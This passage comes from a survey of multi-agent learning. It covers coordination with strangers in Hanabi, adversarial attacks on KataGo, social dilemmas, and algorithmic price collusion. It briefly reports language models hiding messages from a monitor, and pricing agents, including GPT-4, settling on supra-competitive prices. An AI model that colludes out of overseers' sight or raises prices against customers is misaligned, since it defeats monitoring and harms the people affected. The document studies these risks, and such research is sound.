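| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 |
| Imitation of the same human games | 2.12 |

The human-like agents average 22.76 points when playing with copies of themselves. Players who lose all their lives score zero in this test but keep their points under Hu and colleagues' scoring, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

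Off-Belief Learning starts from an agent that uses no conventions and interprets hints only by what they reveal about the cards. It used no human data, yet it came closest to the human-like agents' own score. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied set of partners, including earlier versions of them. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) reports that this method worked well with people in Overcooked. It was not as successful in Hanabi.

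Other-Play's scores show that zero-shot coordination is easier than ad hoc teamwork. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) measured both in three-player Hanabi, where Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with strangers trained by the same method, and 12.18 with an agent trained to imitate people. Forkel and colleagues' record of 24.45 also comes from play between strangers that share an algorithm, so it may overstate how well those agents would play with people.

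People also find it difficult to play with strangers. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), human experts and two programs each played Hanabi with a wide range of unfamiliar people. Both programs outscored the experts overall, but the experts did clearly better than the programs when their partners were also experts, who presumably shared more of their conventions.

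### When teammates can adapt

Repeated play can make unfamiliar partners and opponents less of a problem. In *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012) mixed five learning algorithms in repeated games with two actions per player, and every agent kept learning throughout.

When the players had the same favourite outcome, 95% to 99% of runs ended in a Pareto-optimal result, depending on the algorithm. When their favourites differed, 76% to 81% did. No algorithm was best on every measure.

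The high success rate with a common favourite is partly due to the choice of games. Players ranked the four outcomes without ties, so there was always one best outcome, and the problem of choosing between nine equally good levers could not arise. The agents also had many rounds to correct a mismatch, whereas agents in zero-shot coordination have none.

### Opposed rewards

A program benefits when its opponent makes a mistake but suffers when its partner does. In Carroll and colleagues' zero-sum example, a program plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its human opponent errs. In their team example, a program expects its human partner to find the best outcome, worth 8, but the partner errs and both get 1.

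By the minimax theorem, an exact equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against every opponent, even one trained to beat it. In Go, such a policy would lose no more than half of its games on average if it played each colour equally often. One might hope that superhuman Go programs, which learn by playing millions of games against themselves, come close to this standard.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries that beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They learned only to beat KataGo, not to play Go well.

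The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending games too early and won 99.9% of the time when KataGo did not search ahead. After the researchers blocked that trick, they trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It had these results against the original KataGo:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
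| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost most of its games at that setting.

The weakness is that KataGo misjudges the safety of certain large, ring-shaped groups of stones. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. Other strong Go programs make the same mistake. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer assistance, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in over 90% of games.

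The adversary loses to human amateurs, so the results form a cycle in which KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Skill against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor measure of exploitability, which is how much more than the minimax value a best response can earn. If colours are balanced, the adversary's 97.3% win rate implies that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

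All of this is consistent with the minimax theorem, which covers exact equilibria. Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to one, but Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states and a real program visits only a tiny fraction of them. When both players are copies of the same network, they share its misjudgements, so neither gains much by steering towards positions that would expose them.

### Attempts to defend the Go programs

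KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

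| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against an adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for nine rounds come from different adversaries. The adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, but it won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. The defence therefore made attacks harder without removing the weakness. If colours are balanced, the 81% win rate rules out that the program was playing an equilibrium policy, which a 42% win rate alone would not.

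Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. People see little difference between them, but programs that had learned to resist one version often lost to the next. Because the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. They suggest methods that train against a varied population of opponents, or DeepNash, which approximates an equilibrium directly and has worked in the board game Stratego. They did not test either suggestion.

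### Why the two failures differ

In a two-player zero-sum game, new opponents can exploit a policy only to the extent that it falls short of equilibrium. This shortfall, ε, is the most that any opponent can push the policy's average payoff below the minimax value. The Go experiments show that ε can remain large even in a program that ordinarily plays far better than human professionals.

In a team game, the problem remains even if learning is perfect. Two agents that always pull the same 1-point lever have found an exact team optimum, so more training cannot improve their self-play score. But either of them averages 0.11 points with an agent from another such pair.

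Planning for the worst case also helps little. A player who knows nothing about its partner can guarantee an average of at most 1/(9 + 1/0.9), or about 0.099, by pulling the 0.9 lever slightly more often than each of the others. To earn more, it needs information about its partner. Other-Play assumes that the partner uses the same method, which raises the score to 0.9. Carroll and colleagues' best agent relied on recordings of people.

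## Evidence from settings with mixed interests: dilemmas, markets and language-model agents

Nearly all the tests with unfamiliar partners and opponents used team games or two-player zero-sum games. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue that most real situations are neither. They divide games into three classes. In games of pure common interest, anything that raises one agent's payoff also raises the others'. In games of pure conflicting interest, anything that helps one agent hurts the other. Mixed-motive games fall between these two and form a broad class. The paper's common-interest class is slightly wider than the class of team games, because the agents only have to rank the outcomes in the same order.

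Part of their argument is a count of the 144 different games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The two rankings are exact opposites in only 6 of these games, but they are also identical in only 6, so by this count pure common interest is as rare as pure conflict. The count also treats every game as equally likely, whereas an engineer who writes the reward function can choose to create a team game.

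Dafoe and colleagues also found that papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed about 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research, probably because two-player zero-sum games are unusually tractable. An agent that trains only on these games never has an opportunity to cooperate, and problems of trust and commitment don't arise between teammates either.

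The same paper distinguishes "vertical" from "horizontal" problems. In a vertical problem, one person's goals take priority, as in an assistance game, and a machine that learns those goals comes to share its user's interests. A horizontal problem involves several people with different goals. For example, two perfectly obedient agents that bargain over a price for their owners still have mixed motives.

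*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes further and calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case". It is easy in terms of incentives, since teammates have no reason to lie to each other. But solving Dec-POMDPs is NEXP-complete, and strangers in the lever game do badly despite identical rewards.

Common interest is also a realistic assumption when a single owner puts several agents on one task. According to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, an owner may do this because parts of the task have to happen in different places at once, because the task is too complex for one agent, or so that the other agents can carry on if one fails.

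### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by how the agents' objectives relate and by whether we want the agents to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' objectives | What we want | Payoff class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Team game |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | Cooperation | Mixed-motive game |
| Collusion | Usually overlapping, sometimes the same | Competition | Usually mixed-motive, sometimes a team game |

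When robots jam in a corridor, the jam is miscoordination if they share their points and conflict if each keeps its own. Conflict here covers any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be better for one agent without being worse for another, even if no agent is hostile. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example.

In collusion, agents cooperate successfully in a way that harms others. The agents may even be a team, such as two language models that hide messages from a monitor. In tests that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed a hidden message undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. High rewards for the agents do not rule out harm, because those rewards do not include other people's losses.

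To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this fine-tuning. Clashing conventions are the obvious explanation, but fine-tuning itself might have made the models worse at driving. A pair fine-tuned on the same convention would have been a better comparison.

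Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in a split second or sending messages takes substantial resources. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as capabilities improve, because both come from a mismatch between the agents' objectives and what we want from them.

### Dilemmas in simulated worlds

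Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied what independent learners do when their interests are mixed. They start from a one-round game in which each player cooperates or defects. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

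- R > P and R > S,
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns to exploit each other, and
- T > R, which gives players a motive of greed, or P > S, which gives them a motive of fear.

In a game with many steps, no single action amounts to cooperating. Leibo and colleagues therefore classify whole policies by behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks. They play cooperative and defecting policies against each other and use the average returns as R, P, S and T. If these satisfy the inequalities, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

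In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and each earns more from a capture if the other is nearby. The agents in both games were independent deep Q-learners. Each saw only part of the grid and received its own reward, so both games are POSGs.

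After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam more when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a rival for longer. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted together more often in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to larger networks making the harder strategy easier to learn. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone.

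The researchers controlled how fast the apples grew, so we can say that scarcity caused the aggression within the simulation. The explanation for the effect of network size is less certain, because they varied network size but not the difficulty of each strategy. Still, the opposite results in the two games are evidence against assuming that more capable learners will cooperate more.

### Language models in dilemmas

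Researchers have since tested language models in similar situations. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models prevented collapse only 54% of the time.

Newer results differ widely between models. Across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate between 20% and 50% of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that every model either cooperated far more often than people or did not cooperate at all. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that benefits everyone, people tend to contribute less as the rounds go by. Only one of eleven models did so, and seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

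*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of the prisoner's dilemma a model could see. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time with no history, 99% with one round and 25% with 80 rounds. Only the history changed, so the longer record caused the drop in cooperation. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated, whatever the length.

These experiments mostly measure how a finished model responds to a prompt. Unlike Leibo and colleagues' agents, the models did not learn by reinforcement from the game's payoffs, so the results provide little evidence about where such learning would lead. A high rate of cooperation between similar models also does not establish that they would cooperate with different players. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that cooperation sustained by repeated play weakens when the players differ, and that reasoning models free-ride.

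### Pricing algorithms

The best-studied mixed-motive setting for independent learners is a market. In Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms compete in a single round, each charges about 1.473 in equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.925. Suppose each firm can choose only between these two prices. Under the paper's demand formula, a firm's profit is:

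| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.473** | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| **Firm charges 1.925** | 0.118 | 0.338 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation. If both firms move from the low price to the high one, their combined profit rises by 0.229. But their customers lose about 0.388, by the usual measure of consumer surplus for this kind of demand, so the firms and customers together are worse off by about 0.159. Collusion is therefore a market failure even though the sellers are cooperating with each other.

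If the firms ignore the past, the two-price game is a potential game with only one equilibrium, in which both charge the low price. The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment observed the previous period's prices. With this information, a firm may avoid cutting its price because its rival might respond with a cut, so high prices can also be an equilibrium.

Memory can remove the potential as well. An example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and γ = 0.9, starting just after both players have cooperated. The first player either always cooperates or always defects, and the second either always defects or copies the first player's last move. Suppose the first player begins with always cooperating and the second with always defecting. If they take turns switching policies, with the first player going first, they return to the original pair after four switches,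 which change the switching player's value by 10, −1, 16 and 20. An exact value potential would require these changes to sum to zero, so none exists, and the convergence theorem for Markov potential games no longer applies.

Calvano and colleagues therefore had no guarantee that learning would converge, or that it would reach an equilibrium if it did. They gave each agent 15 possible prices and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Nearly all sessions converged, and with mid-range settings this took 850,000 periods on average. Profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the combination they examined most closely, about half the sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and on average agents lost only 0.2% by not playing a best response.

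Two controls suggested that the threat of retaliation mattered. Agents without memory gained little over competitive profits, and the gain also fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35 instead of 0.95. Calvano and colleagues then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old prices. The researchers interpret this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

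### Whether the agents learned to punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and then examined the finished policies with learning switched off. Prices ended up about 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival's price also fell in 1,013 of the pairs, the same response Calvano and colleagues had found.

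But when the researchers forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price also fell in 960 pairs. That response has no obvious use in deterring price cuts. In 914 pairs, the policies returned to the same pattern of prices from every possible starting point, so high prices would have returned after any disturbance.

The supposed punishment did not make cheating unprofitable either. A one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible policy against the frozen partner raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the pairs, at least one agent could have gained by deviating. These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.2% loss in the original study. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. The new study's main runs stopped after two million steps, while Calvano and colleagues waited until strategies had stayed the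 same for 100,000 periods.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the agents in cross-play, which paired agents that had trained separately. Prices fell from 67% of the way to the monopoly price to 13%. The high prices were a convention between two agents that had trained together, much like the convention about which robot crosses the corridor first.

High prices can also persist because the agents stop exploring before they discover that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners with limited experimentation can lock in high prices this way, and gives a lower bound on the probability. Customers pay the same whether high prices come from this failure to learn or from the threat of punishment, but the remedy may differ. More exploration could undo a failure to learn, but where agents can sustain high prices by punishing undercutting, it might only help them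 discover an effective punishment.

The simulations do not show how often this happens in real markets. At one price change a minute, 850,000 periods would take about 19 months. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used for pricing, and that other algorithms can behave differently.

### Language models that set prices

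Language models need no such training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 periods and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nothing in their instructions suggested colluding, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level.

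The researchers compared two prompts. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The first prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. The rest of the experiment was the same, so the wording caused the difference. In February 2026 they reran the first prompt with GPT-5.2, which charged 1.79 on average, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price.

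Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars might help explain the agents' pricing. The agents wrote down plans between periods, and some of these plans mentioned avoiding a price war. The researchers rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence warning of price wars, and let the agent choose again. It set substantially higher prices. The stated concern can therefore affect behaviour, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars.

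Such agents can also limit competition when they set quantities rather than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose how much of several goods to produce divided the markets between them.

### Fuel prices in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied whether pricing software has raised prices outside simulations, using data on German fuel stations, which gained wide access to such software in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices.

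Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might adopt software in response to changes in its local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that makes the station more likely to adopt but should not otherwise affect its margin. If that assumption holds, the estimate measures the effect of adoption on margins.

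In an earlier version of the study, Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. A 28% rise would take a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10. In the published version, they also report that margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped those stations too.

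Hammond and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted to collude. The study supports the conclusion that adoption weakened competition, but it includes no direct observations of the algorithms, so it can't show whether they learned to do this by themselves. Clark and Ershov (2023), in the related *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, raise another possibility, that a software supplier serving several competitors could act as a hub for coordination.

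The distinction matters legally because, as Calvano and colleagues note, competition law usually targets explicit agreements, which agents that learn separately never make. US officials are applying existing law to pricing software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). In June 2026, Californian drivers sued fuel station operators over their alleged use of an AI tool to inflate prices, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026).

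### Training language models as teammates or opponents

Developers also train language models together and usually choose the payoff class themselves. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models such a system as a Dec-POMDP. Each agent is a language model whose observations include its prompt and the messages it receives. An action is a whole response, and all agents receive the same joint reward.

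A common method is MAGRPO, a multi-agent version of the single-agent algorithm GRPO. The trainer runs the team several times on a task, scores each joint result, and adjusts every agent by the same amount, according to how far the score was above or below the average for those runs. In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) use a related method with a joint reward for quality, speed and low coordination overhead. They report that their agents worked three times as fast as a single agent and passed 74.6% of coding tests.

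Treating each model as a separate single-agent problem can fail even here. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a finding that unmodified GRPO is unstable with several agents, and that rescaling updates separately for each agent fixes this. *History Matters* (2026) summarises a comparison in which separate value estimates worked well on short tasks with frequent rewards, while a centralised critic did better on tasks that were long or had rare rewards.

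The survey also lists free-riding as a problem that MAGRPO does not directly address. In a team game, this is a problem of credit assignment rather than motive. An agent that contributes nothing to a good result gets the same positive update as the teammate that did the work, so it may take a long time to learn to help. Some systems therefore add individual rewards for contributions or tool use. The agents' rewards then differ, so the problem is strictly no longer a Dec-POMDP. A difference reward preserves the team's incentives, but a bonus for using tools could lead an agent to call one when doing so hurts the team.

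Self-play on zero-sum games is the main alternative. In *SPIRAL* (2025), one language model plays both sides of two-player games, and the skills it learns carry over to other reasoning tasks. Self-play kept producing improvements, while training against a fixed opponent failed. *Stratagem* (2026) explains that SPIRAL tracks the average result for each role separately, so the model doesn't get credit merely for playing the side with an advantage.

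The zero-sum assumption is correct for the games that SPIRAL uses, and better reasoning is useful whatever the payoffs. But using a strategy from a zero-sum game in a mixed-motive one can lower the players' combined payoff. Suppose East's parcel is urgent and West's is ordinary, and the corridor robots keep their own points but play the equilibrium policies for rival firms. Together they earn about 24.6 points, compared with 28 or 29 if they follow either fixed order.

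### When a mixed-motive problem is modelled as a team

If one developer trains several agents on one reward, the training problem is a team problem. The agents may no longer face a team problem once different companies buy them and each company judges its own agent by its own results. Hammond and colleagues stress that agents can do what their owners want and still end up in conflict, because the owners' interests differ.

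Suppose the corridor robots can't read each other's labels but can exchange messages without penalty. Trained as a team, they learn to announce their labels honestly and let an urgent parcel go first, with East going first if the labels match. This is the best possible plan for the team. Now suppose each robot keeps its own points. On a morning when East's parcel is ordinary and West's is urgent, honesty earns East 9 points and West 20. If East falsely announces an urgent parcel, it goes first and earns 10, while West earns 18. The team optimum is therefore no longer an equilibrium, because East can exploit West's policy of believing every message.

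One way to reveal this is to freeze one robot and retrain the other on its owner's reward alone. Any gain is a lower bound on how much that owner could profit by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's best-response calculation serves the same purpose for pricing agents. Testing the robots with their training partners would not reveal the problem, because those partners are always honest. Cross-play would also miss it if all the teams had learned the same honest rule.

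A shared reward also leaves out disputes about who benefits. Without messages, the two fixed crossing orders are equally good for the team, so a team algorithm could choose either. But West's owner averages 13.5 points if East goes first and 15 if West does, so the two owners would have to bargain over the order.

Better learning does not fix a team objective that leaves out some of the people affected. If two pricing agents were trained on the sum of their profits, their team optimum would be monopoly prices. If the reward also included customers' gains and losses, the competitive prices in the earlier example would score 0.159 higher than the monopoly prices.
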